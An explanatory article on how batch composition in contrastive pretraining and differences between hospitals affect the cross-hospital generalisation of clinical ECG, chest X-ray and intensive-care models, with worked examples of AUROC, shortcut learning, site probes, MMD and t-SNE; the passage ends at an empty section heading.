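# Training-batch composition and the generalisation of clinical self-supervised models across hospitals

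## Background: pretraining on pooled hospital data and the kinds of distribution shift

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using a task built from the data themselves. The network learns to condense each recording or image into a short summary that other models can use. The method suits medicine because hospitals hold millions of recordings, while expert labels are slow and expensive to obtain. Developers increasingly pool the archives of several hospitals to get enough recordings and a wide enough range of patients. However, the model's accuracy can drop sharply when it is used at hospitals whose patients, machines and practices differ from those in the archives.

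Pretraining uses a small batch of examples at each step. A developer can fill each batch from a single hospital or from several, and this choice can change how much the network learns about patients and how much it learns about hospitals.

### From unlabelled recordings to a prediction at another hospital

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The usual recording lasts ten seconds and consists of 12 voltage traces, or leads. Cardiologists use it to identify rhythm disturbances and signs of disease. Neural networks can also estimate a patient's age and sex from it, which human readers cannot do. Researchers like to use these two predictions as test tasks because every hospital has age and sex labels.

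In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026) pooled 5.2 million unlabelled ECGs from four cohorts. A cohort is a set of patients' records from one source, such as a hospital, a health network or a volunteer study. Three of the cohorts came from hospitals (Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, Vanderbilt in Nashville and Zhongshan in Shanghai), and the fourth was CODE, a large Brazilian primary-care cohort.

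Pretraining on the pool produces an encoder, a network that turns each ECG into a list of numbers called its embedding. Here the input is seven seconds of eight leads (the other four add no information), or 22,400 voltage readings, and the embedding has 256 numbers. The individual numbers have no assigned meanings, but the distances between the embeddings of different ECGs matter.

To make predictions from the embeddings, the team ran the Boston ECGs through the encoder and trained a prediction head on the output. This small model maps each embedding to a label: age, sex, a weakly pumping left ventricle, or death within five years. The team then applied the same encoder and head to ECGs from other cohorts without retraining either.

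Many groups now pretrain on large ECG collections. Diamant, Reinertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Patient contrastive learning*, pretrained on 3.2 million ECGs from one Boston hospital, then trained and tested simple linear models at another. Across four tasks and six sizes of labelled training set, those models beat networks trained from scratch by 51% on average. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* pretrained a self-supervised model on over a million ECGs and tested it on 11 outside cohorts. Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026), in *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, used up to 11 million ECGs and found that more data still helped at that size for most of the methods they compared.

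### Batches, positive pairs and negatives

A network cannot process millions of recordings at once, so each training step uses a group of them called a batch. The training program computes a loss for the batch, a number that is high when the network does the task badly, and adjusts the network's parameters slightly to lower it. Khattak's and Diamant's teams both used batches of 1,024 ECGs, two from each of 512 patients.

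The task in both cases was contrastive learning, in which the network learns to recognise which items in the batch belong together. In an example from Diamant and colleagues, patient A had one ECG in 1988 and another in 2001. These form a positive pair, so their embeddings should match. An ECG from patient B is a negative for both, so its embedding should be further away. In a batch of 1,024, each ECG has one partner and 1,022 negatives. The loss (usually InfoNCE) falls as the partner becomes easier to pick out. It is computed on the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder, and developers discard that network after pretraining.

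Positive pairs are also commonly formed from two altered copies of the same recording, or from two consecutive segments of it. Pairing ECGs from two visits by one patient is appealing because the day, the exact electrode positions and the noise differ while the heart is the same, although both visits are usually to the same hospital.

Because the negatives are the other items in the batch, the batch's composition determines which comparisons the network is trained on. In a mixed batch, with examples from several cohorts, a Boston ECG is compared with negatives from Shanghai and Brazil. In a single-cohort batch, which Khattak and colleagues call an In-Distribution Batch, the same ECG is compared only with those of other Boston patients.

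### AUROC and MAE

Most results in this field are reported using one of two measures. For yes-or-no labels, the standard measure is AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients who later died, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model ranks every pair correctly except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

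The usual measure of error for quantities such as age is mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference between the predicted and true values. If three patients are 50, 60 and 70 years old and the model predicts 54, 57 and 75, the errors are 4, 3 and 5 years and the MAE is 4 years.

If a new hospital's machine raises every output by a constant amount, the ranking of the outputs and the AUROC stay the same, but the MAE grows. MAE also depends on how varied the patients' ages are. The middle half of patients span 12 years of age in UK Biobank, a British volunteer study, and 25 years in CODE, a Brazilian dataset, so a model that predicted the typical age for everyone would have a lower MAE in UK Biobank. Comparing MAEs across cohorts is therefore not very informative, and a fair comparison tests both models on the same patients.

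### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A prediction head h takes the output of an encoder f, so the prediction for a recording x is h(f(x)). Training on labels changes only h if the encoder is frozen, and both h and f if it is fine-tuned. Khattak's team mostly kept the encoder frozen, partly because they could then compute every embedding once and reuse it. Freezing the encoder also tests pretraining more cleanly, since the head can use only the pretrained embedding.

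Fine-tuning the encoder usually gives better results than keeping it frozen. In *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026), a comparison of four pretrained ECG models, fine-tuning raised the mean AUROC for one inherited heart-muscle disease from 0.828 to 0.925. The gap can be much wider when labels are few. In *Contrastive Representation Learning Helps Cross-Institutional Knowledge Transfer*, Liu, Ramnarayan and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model at a general children's intensive care unit and adapted it to a cardiac one, to predict whether a child taken off a ventilator would need the breathing tube back within 48 hours. With 5% of the cardiac unit's training data, the frozen encoder gave an AUROC of 0.510, close to chance, and the fine-tuned one gave 0.736. However, this fine-tuning used labels from the unit where the model was to be used, so it isn't an option for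 a hospital that receives a finished model and has no labels of its own.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Let x be the recording and y the label, and let P₁ and P₂ be probabilities at the first and second hospitals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) adds a third variable, z, for the true state of the patient's body, which nobody observes directly and x measures imperfectly. Names vary between papers, so the table lists the common alternatives.

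| Shift | What differs between hospitals | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of recordings | Population shift, when the patients differ |
| Prevalence shift | P(y), how common the outcome is | Label shift, target shift |
| Changed relation | P(y\|x), what a given recording implies | Concept shift; annotation shift, when labelling differs |
| Acquisition shift | P(x\|z), how the body becomes a recording | Domain shift |

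In a pure covariate shift, P₁(x) ≠ P₂(x) while P₁(y|x) = P₂(y|x). Patients average 64 years old in the Boston cohort and 54 in CODE, so ECGs typical of old age are more common in Boston, but a given ECG would mean the same thing in both places. This is in principle the mildest case, because a rule that is right at one hospital is right at the other, provided the training data cover the kinds of patient found there. Castro and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees performance outside that range. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the more hopeful claim that self-supervised pretraining reduces a model's sensitivity to changes in P(x). This can hold only for variation that the pretraining task trains the network to ignore. Lewis, Picard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* that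 a developer can make a network insensitive to random alterations of its training images, but that it is unclear which alterations would imitate a new hospital.

Prevalence shift means P₁(y) ≠ P₂(y). Among patients with five years of follow-up, 35% of the Boston cohort died within that time, against 9% in the Brazilian CODE cohort and 0.4% in UK Biobank. Suppose an ECG sign appears in half of the patients who die within five years and in a tenth of those who survive, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign has a 73% chance of dying at the Boston death rate, 33% at the CODE rate and 2% at the UK Biobank rate. A model that learned its probabilities in Boston would greatly overestimate the risk for UK Biobank participants. Its AUROC would not change, because AUROC compares deaths with survivors and the recordings within each group are distributed the same way in every cohort.

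The example follows Castro and colleagues in holding P(x|y) fixed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, define prevalence shift with P(y|x) fixed. The two definitions conflict, as the 73% and the 2% show. Under the second, prevalence could change only if P(x) changed too, which would make it a covariate shift. In their experiments, however, they create prevalence shift by resampling images by label, which keeps P(x|y) fixed and so matches Castro and colleagues' definition.

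A change in the relation between inputs and labels, P₁(y|x) ≠ P₂(y|x), is harder to deal with. Two hospitals may grade the same finding on different scales, or one may treat a condition early that the other leaves alone, so that identical ECGs lead to different outcomes. Unlabelled data from the second hospital cannot reveal this, because the difference lies in the labels. The two intensive care units may be an example. A model trained at the general unit reached an AUROC of 0.709 at the cardiac unit, where a model trained on local data reached 0.785. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to systematic differences in physiology and practice, not just a different mix of inputs. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the causes, because the units differed in nearly everything at once (84.8% of episodes at one were cardiac, against 1.6% at the other).

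Acquisition shift changes the recording but not the patient, so P₁(x|z) ≠ P₂(x|z). The change can be obvious, as when a model built for 12-lead hospital ECGs is applied to single-lead recordings from a handheld device, one of the cases in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026). It can also be less visible. Within CODE, Khattak and colleagues compared ECGs from two types of device and found no obvious difference in the waveforms, but the frequency spectra differed slightly, with a small extra peak near 100 Hz for one type. Processing can have the same effect. Their cleaning step filters out interference from the local electricity supply, which is at 60 Hz in Boston and 50 Hz in Shanghai, so the filtered signal could indicate which country it came from.

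Roschewitz and colleagues class acquisition shift as a kind of covariate shift, with P(y|x) unchanged. This is an approximation, because the same input can mean different things on different machines. Doctors detect a thickened heart wall partly from high voltages on an ECG, and if one machine recorded every beat a fifth too small, the same recorded voltage would imply a thicker wall on that machine. The classification matters because different shifts need different remedies. Recalibrating a model's outputs can correct for a change in prevalence, but Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same correction may do serious harm when the cause is a new scanner. They also found scanner changes hard to notice from outputs alone. With 250 mammography exams, comparing the model's outputs caught a quarter of such shifts, while comparing embeddings caught at least 80% with every trained encoder they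 tried, which shows that embeddings carry a good deal of information about the machine.

### Seen and unseen cohorts

"Outside data" has a clear meaning with one dataset and one model, but pretraining makes it ambiguous because the encoder and the head learn from different sources. In Khattak's pipeline, the head learned only from Boston labels, so Shanghai and CODE are outside data for the head but not for the encoder, which was pretrained on a pool that included their unlabelled ECGs. A cohort is "seen" if its unlabelled data were used to pretrain the encoder, and "unseen" otherwise. Boston, Nashville, Shanghai and CODE are seen; UK Biobank and PTB-XL, a public German dataset, are unseen. The terms apply to the source, not the individual patient, so Boston is seen even though the team kept its test ECGs out of pretraining. A hospital that buys a finished model will normally be unseen.

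Test scores can overstate a model's performance when they come from cohorts it saw in pretraining. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023) reports that REMEDIS, an earlier encoder, scored 97.3% when classifying kidney tumours on microscope slides from a public archive used in its pretraining, but 79.0% on slides from elsewhere. The paper's own encoder, UNI, went from 94.7% to 96.3% on the same two test sets, so the outside slides were not simply harder. Al-Masud and Strodthoff found that one ECG model benefited from being tested on datasets used in its pretraining. They also showed that further unlabelled pretraining on the target dataset, before any training on labels, improved results on nearly all tasks.

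The general size of the advantage remains uncertain. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much the robustness scores of 20 encoders rose on slides from the same public archive. Scores rose by a median factor of 1.36 for the nine encoders whose pretraining data included the archive, and by 1.26 for the other 11. Even the score of an encoder trained on ordinary photographs rose by a factor of 1.21, so most of the rise came from the slides themselves.

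When batches mix data from several hospitals, pretraining on a cohort could either help or hurt performance on it. Contrastive training on pooled data trains the encoder to distinguish the particular cohorts in the pool, so a head trained on another hospital's labels may do worst on a cohort seen in pretraining.

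## Why models fail at new hospitals, and why adding hospitals does not always help

Models learned to recognise hospitals well before self-supervised pretraining became common. Researchers first described the problem in models trained with labels, mostly on chest X-rays, and the mechanism is easiest to follow in those models.

### How a shortcut forms

A shortcut is a feature that lowers the training loss but does not carry the intended medical meaning. The hospital's identity becomes a shortcut when a disease is more common at some training hospitals than at others and the recordings show which hospital they came from. A network can then lower its loss by predicting the disease more often for recordings from the hospitals where it is more common, regardless of the patient's condition.

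Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, and 30% of the patients at A have pneumonia but only 3% of those at B. A model that recognises nothing except the hospital gives every patient at A a risk of 30% and every patient at B a risk of 3%. A pooled test set of the same make-up has 330 patients with pneumonia and 1,670 without, or 551,100 pairs to rank:

- In 291,000 pairs the ill patient is from A and the other from B, so the model ranks them correctly.
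- In 239,100 pairs both patients are from the same hospital and have the same score. A tie counts as half.
- In 21,000 pairs the ill patient is from B and the other from A, so the model ranks them wrongly.

The AUROC is (291,000 + 119,550) / 551,100, or 0.74. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. For any two hospitals, a model of this kind has an AUROC of ½ + ½(a − b) on the pooled data, where a is the high-rate hospital's share of the ill patients and b is its share of the patients who are not ill. Here a is 0.91 and b is 0.42.

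A real network also uses information from the lungs. Suppose a sign on the X-ray appears in half of the patients with pneumonia and a tenth of those without, at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, the presence of the sign multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 5. Being at A instead of B multiplies them by 14, so the hospital is much stronger evidence than the sign. A model that combines both correctly predicts a 19% risk of pneumonia for a patient at A without the sign and a 13% risk for a patient at B with it.

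The model is then tested at hospital C, where half of the images look like A's and half like B's, for reasons unrelated to who is ill. The AUROCs are as follows.

| What the model uses | A and B pooled | Within A or within B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital only | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sign only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A developer who looked only at the pooled score would choose the model that uses both the sign and the hospital, although it is no better at A or B than the model that uses the sign alone, and clearly worse at C. More images from A and B would not correct this, because the hospital does predict pneumonia in the training data.

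The harm depends on what images from the new hospital, C, look like. If they all resembled A's, the model would rank C's patients as well as is possible from the sign alone, and only its risk estimates could be wrong, as with any prevalence shift.

### The chest X-ray studies

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar real case, using 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a patient-care network in Indiana. In the data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of this gap was real, because most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used on inpatients too unstable to travel. Part of it came from labelling,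 because the program used to label Mount Sinai's images from their reports also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. Technicians place a metal marker in the image to show left and right, and these markers differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

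The team then trained a pneumonia model on Mount Sinai and NIH images together. Its AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the pooled set.

In Indiana, which contributed no training images, the pooled model scored 0.815. The difference between the training hospitals had inflated its earlier score of 0.931, though Zech and colleagues present the fall from that score as a failure to generalise. The Indiana score was higher than the model's score within either training hospital, and higher than the Indiana scores of models trained on NIH images alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai images alone (0.756). Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all these figures are uncertain, but they do not suggest that pooling hurt performance.

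The better evidence for the shortcut comes from an experiment that varied only the disease rates. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled test set and 0.641 in Indiana. With the rates reversed, it scored 0.849 and 0.683. The 95% intervals for the Indiana scores overlap, so the size of the harm is uncertain. However, all four unbalanced training sets gave a higher pooled score and a lower Indiana score than the balanced one.

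These shortcuts can also form inside a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient from emergency-department images without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% among inpatients and 32.8% in the emergency department.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) describe a more extreme case in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They noticed that many published models had been trained on COVID-19 images from one source and normal images from another. With such data, a is 1 and b is 0 in the formula above, so a model that recognises only the source gets a perfect AUROC. They rebuilt a dataset of this type from 408 COVID-19 images, gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 NIH images without the disease. They also built a second dataset that seemed safer because both groups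 of images came from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. The average AUROC was above 0.99 on new images from the training dataset, and 0.70 or 0.76 on images from the other dataset. The gap remained when they used simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19 in it. That makes it less likely that the gap was due to different degrees of illness in the two datasets.

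They also edited images to find out what the models relied on. In one image from a patient without COVID-19, they replaced the left-right marker with the marker from a COVID-19 image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only about four had as large an effect.

Testing a model at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed front to back or back to front, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If COVID-19 patients at both were more often men, or more often imaged front to back because they were too ill to stand, a model could rely on these cues and still perform well at the new hospital.

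For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that doctors treat by inserting a chest drain, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.85 on a subset of X-rays with drains and 0.77 on a subset without. Adding hospitals would do little to stop a model from using drains as a shortcut, because all hospitals use them.

Later results are more mixed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that were each built to detect one kind of shortcut. Sharpness and contrast distinguished the positive from the negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

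*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies from 2022 to 2025, in which several models lost little performance at outside hospitals. AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for a chest CT model and from 0.95 to 0.91 for a prostate MRI model. Six studies are too few to show how common such results are.

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital and still separate sick patients from healthy ones. In *NeuroPlast*, a pneumonia model trained on children's X-rays from Guangzhou fell from 97.9% accuracy to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its AUROC there was still 0.949, so it ranked the patients well, but it classified too many of them as ill. A new decision threshold could largely correct this. A skin cancer model in the same work failed more seriously, detecting 45.2% of melanomas in the Vienna data it was trained on and 18.6% in data from Barcelona.

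### Adding a hospital with a different disease rate

One remedy is to train on data from more hospitals, so that no single hospital dominates. Whether this works depends partly on how the added hospital's disease rate compares with the original hospital's.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used four public chest X-ray datasets and nine labels, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one model on a single hospital's images and another on the same images plus a second hospital's. They then tested both models at both hospitals. The model trained on more images should have an advantage, since the added images come from one of the test hospitals.

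They measured worst-group accuracy by dividing the test patients into four groups (with and without the disease at each hospital), calculating the accuracy in each and taking the lowest. A model that classifies patients at the low-rate hospital as healthy, whether or not they have the disease, can have an excellent pooled AUROC, but its worst-group accuracy will be close to zero.

Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital alone and fell for the others, as expected if the model was using the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis. For most diseases, worst-group accuracy fell more when the added hospital had a lower disease rate than the original one. Leaving out images to equalise the disease rates raised worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47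 cases, but above the single-hospital model's level in only 33.

Differences in disease rate between hospitals did not always harm the model. The rate of enlarged hearts ranged from 2.5% to 17% across the four datasets, yet adding a second hospital to the training data nearly always helped with that label. For pneumonia, it seldom helped and often hurt. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on the hospital as a clue. This fits the worked example, where the hospital multiplied the odds by 14 and the sign only by 5. If the sign had multiplied them by 50, the model would have ranked patients mainly by the sign.

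Worst-group accuracy depends on the decision threshold as well as on what the model has learned. It was low throughout, with a median of 0.16 for pneumonia and 0.36 for an enlarged heart, and a different threshold might have changed the count of 47. The study therefore supports the claim that the shortcut is common more strongly than the claim that adding a hospital hurts in 43% of cases.

### Similarity to the hospital where the model will be used

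Hospitals also differ in their patients, treatments and record-keeping, so a model meant for one hospital's patients may get worse when it is also trained on very different ones. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied this in *The Data Addition Dilemma* by predicting which intensive-care patients would die, using records from 12 American hospitals. They used 1,500 stays from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUROC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

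A simplified formula shows how more data can hurt. Let n₁ be the number of records from the hospital's own patients, n the total number of training records, and δ₁ and δ₂ the distances of the hospital's own records and the added records from the patients the model will meet. If distances simply averaged, the distance of the whole training set would be

δ = (n₁/n) δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n) δ₂.

If a hospital adds data from three others of equal size, its own share of the training set falls to a quarter. If δ₂ is much larger than δ₁, the combined training set is less like the hospital's own patients, and the extra records have to compensate for that. For most measures of distance, the distance of a combined training set is not a simple average of its sources' distances, but Shen and colleagues derive conditions under which adding a source still increases it.

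In one study, researchers chose which hospitals to add by training a simple classifier to tell a candidate hospital's records from the target's. If the classifier cannot separate them, the hospitals are similar. At one hospital, a model trained on local data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar instead lowered it to 0.826. Adding the same number of records from a mixture of hospitals did not change it.

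The classifier only roughly predicted how much AUROC changed when a model moved between hospitals. The correlation was −0.30, so the classifier accounted for about a tenth of the variation. Differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates had no significant correlation with the change, so a developer can't safely choose partner hospitals by comparing patient characteristics.

### More patients or more kinds of patient

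A developer who does not know where a model will be used cannot choose similar hospitals for training, so variety may be more useful. In *Embracing cohort heterogeneity in clinical machine learning development*, Schinkel, Bennis and colleagues (2023) tested this while keeping the number of patients fixed. Their models used laboratory results and vital signs to predict whether an emergency patient's blood culture would grow bacteria. They trained one model on 6,000 patients from a university hospital in Amsterdam, and another on 3,000 of those patients plus 3,000 from the Zaans Medical Center, another Dutch hospital.

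At Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, whose data neither model was trained on, the mixed model had an AUROC of 0.756 and the single-hospital model 0.739. The difference of 0.017 is small but clear (95% interval 0.011 to 0.024). When Boston and Zaans swapped roles, with training on Amsterdam and Boston and testing at Zaans, the mixed model was ahead by 0.010, but the interval included zero.

Schinkel and colleagues attribute the gain to dilution, meaning that patterns peculiar to one hospital count for less when the training set includes two. The experiment does not quite establish this, because they did not train a model on Zaans patients alone, and those patients may simply have been better training data for Boston. The mixed model's risk estimates in Boston were also less accurate than the single-hospital model's, because it was overconfident about the few patients it rated as high risk.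 The team suspects the cause was a difference in the rate of positive cultures between the hospitals, so the problem that caused shortcuts on X-rays may have been present here in a milder form.

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* also recommends mixed cohorts, and adds that a model may transfer better if the mixture partly represents the patients the model is meant for. This explains much of the disagreement, because the studies addressed different problems. Shen's team wanted to improve a model for a hospital that already had its own records, where adding dissimilar records can reduce performance. For a hospital that supplied no records, the situation Schinkel's team studied, training on only one other hospital risks learning that hospital's peculiarities.

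The amount of training data matters separately from the number of hospitals. When Compton and colleagues removed images to keep the training set the same size, adding a second hospital did harm in 51% of comparisons instead of 43%, so some of the benefit of adding hospitals comes from having more images. The type of model also matters. Shen and colleagues found that adding data from even the three least similar hospitals slightly improved one neural network's predictions at one of their test hospitals. Neural networks usually need more data than simpler models, so they have more to gain from additional records, even unsuitable ones.

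A hospital with few records of its own therefore has the most to gain from pooling, especially if its partners have similar patients and disease rates. Pooling is riskiest when the disease is hard to see, the hospital is easy to recognise from its records, and disease rates differ widely between hospitals.

### Pooling recordings without labels

Several teams have tried to build models that transfer between intensive-care units. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) addresses this for deep-learning models that predict adverse events. More recent work has turned to self-supervised pretraining, in which the encoder is trained without labels and so cannot learn that one hospital has more disease.

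In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther (2025) used three collections of intensive-care records: MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. They pretrained a network on two collections to forecast later measurements from earlier ones, then fine-tuned it to predict death using labels from the third. They compared it with the same network trained from scratch on those labels. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many of the patients flagged by the model actually die. Random guessing would give a score equal to the death rate, and a perfect model would score 100%.

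| Collection left out of pretraining | Labelled stays | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 1,000 | 36.2% | 27.6% |
| MIMIC-III | 9,000 | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | 1,000 | 29.0% | 26.1% |
| MIMIC-IV | 9,000 | 38.8% | 38.4% |
| eICU | 1,000 | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| eICU | 9,000 | 35.2% | 31.6% |

Pretraining helped in every row, and it helped more with fewer labels in all three collections. Freezing the encoder removed much of the benefit. With 9,000 labelled stays, a frozen encoder did worse than training from scratch on both MIMIC-IV (32.2%) and eICU (29.5%).

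Jagd and colleagues conclude that large and diverse pretraining data are crucial, but their experiment does not isolate the effect of diversity because it does not compare pretraining on one hospital with pretraining on several. Both MIMIC collections come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so pretraining on one and testing on the other does not show how a network performs at a new hospital. The eICU results are a proper outside test, since eICU covers 208 American hospitals, but the pretraining data came from Beth Israel Deaconess alone. The experiment shows that unlabelled records from one hospital can help at others once local labels are available.

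The paediatric ventilation study has the same limitation, because Liu and colleagues pretrained on a single unit, but it does add evidence on when data from another unit are useful. With all of the cardiac unit's labels, the fine-tuned model was hardly better than one trained only on local data (an AUROC of 0.788 against 0.785). With 5% of the labels, it was ahead by 0.02, which is less than the standard deviations across repeated runs (about 0.05).

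In the ECG study, which compared one cohort with several, Khattak and colleagues found that combining cohorts in contrastive pretraining improved performance on data like the training data and reduced it on other data. The two-hospital shortcut cannot explain that loss, because it forms when a model learns from labels at hospitals with different disease rates. Here the encoder had no labels, and the prediction head had labels from Boston only. If hospital information caused the loss, it must have entered the embeddings during pretraining.

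## Measuring how much an embedding reveals about the hospital

Researchers know which hospital each recording came from, so they can check whether an encoder's embeddings contain hospital information. They can train a classifier to predict the hospital from the embeddings, calculate a statistical distance between different hospitals' embeddings, plot the embeddings, or look at which ones lie closest together. These checks can give conflicting results for the same encoder, and finding hospital information does not by itself show that it affects predictions.

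### Site probes

A site probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the hospital from frozen embeddings. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) used a typical method. They sampled 7,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals, ran them through the frozen encoder, fitted a logistic regression to some of the embeddings and measured its accuracy on the rest. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

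Random guessing gives an accuracy of 1/K when K hospitals are equally represented, or 50% for two hospitals. But if 90% of the sample came from one hospital, a probe that always predicted that hospital would be 90% accurate. A patient's recordings should all be in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the probe can score well by recognising patients.

Even with a balanced sample, 50% is not always the right baseline for a probe's accuracy. In the earlier example, 30% of hospital A's patients and 3% of hospital B's had pneumonia. If an encoder's embeddings revealed only who had pneumonia, a probe could assign every patient with pneumonia to A and everyone else to B. It would be right for 30% of A's patients and 97% of B's, an accuracy of 63.5%. Differences in age or sex have the same effect, so a probe's accuracy reflects the patients as well as the machines.

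A probe can also miss hospital information. Logistic regression can only separate hospitals with a flat boundary, so it would fail if one hospital's embeddings surrounded the other's. Accuracy also depends on the layer probed. After contrastive pretraining, Bouaziz and Chebouba's probe was 98.9% accurate on the encoder's output, but 89.1% accurate on the output of the small extra network that developers discard. The encoder's output is the layer to probe because the prediction head receives it.

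A probe can predict the hospital with high accuracy even when the hospital affects only a small part of the embedding. For example, if one of the embedding's 512 numbers is always slightly higher at one hospital, a probe can be 100% accurate even though the other 511 describe the patient.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two sets of embeddings are without training a classifier. It compares the average similarity within each hospital to the average similarity between them:

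MMD² = mean k(a, a′) + mean k(b, b′) − 2 × mean k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are embeddings from the first hospital, and b and b′ are from the second. The function k is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. A common choice is k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly k falls.

Suppose each embedding is a single number and σ is 1. Hospital A's embeddings are 0 and 1, and hospital B's are 2 and 3. The average similarity is 0.803 within each hospital, counting each embedding's similarity to itself, and 0.222 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 0.444, or 1.16. If A had 0 and 2 while B had 1 and 3, their embeddings would overlap and MMD² would be 0.22. It would be zero if both hospitals had the same two values.

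The result depends heavily on σ. With σ = 10, the 1.16 in the example falls to 0.04. With a very small σ, each embedding resembles only itself, and both arrangements give 1. An MMD value therefore means little on its own, and two encoders are hard to compare if their embeddings are on different scales. Researchers often set σ to the median distance between embeddings, then shuffle the hospital labels many times to see what values arise by chance.

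With enough recordings, even a trivial difference will be larger than chance would produce. Like a probe, MMD also responds to differences between patients. Hinke (2025), a bachelor's thesis on scanner differences in pathology, concludes that MMD may detect shifts that do not affect a model's performance.

### Two-dimensional maps

Many papers plot embeddings in two dimensions, coloured by hospital. The usual method is t-SNE, which converts the distances between embeddings into probabilities that they are neighbours. It then arranges the points so that the probabilities in the plot match the original ones as closely as possible. It penalises separating two close neighbours far more than misplacing two distant points.

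A t-SNE map shows fairly well which embeddings are close together, but not how far apart the clusters are. The size of a cluster also means little, because t-SNE adjusts for density and draws tight and loose groups at similar sizes. The settings and the random starting positions can change the map, and some settings produce clumps from random data with no groups in it.

Maps can also hide differences, since two dimensions cannot preserve everything in an embedding of several hundred numbers. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) scanned lung-cancer specimens on six machines and mapped the embeddings from five encoders with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE. The embeddings clustered by scanner in the maps for four encoders, but not in the map for the fifth, UNI. They then trained heads to predict a cancer mutation and measured how much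 the output for one specimen varied between scanners, relative to its average. The variation was 0.40 for UNI and between 0.32 and 0.45 for the others, so UNI was about as consistent as the others.

In the ECG study, Khattak and colleagues found that t-SNE maps showed clusters by cohort after pretraining with mixed batches, but no visible clusters after pretraining with single-cohort batches. This suggests that batch composition changed the embeddings, but they may still contain hospital information even when the map shows no clusters.

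### Nearest neighbours in pathology

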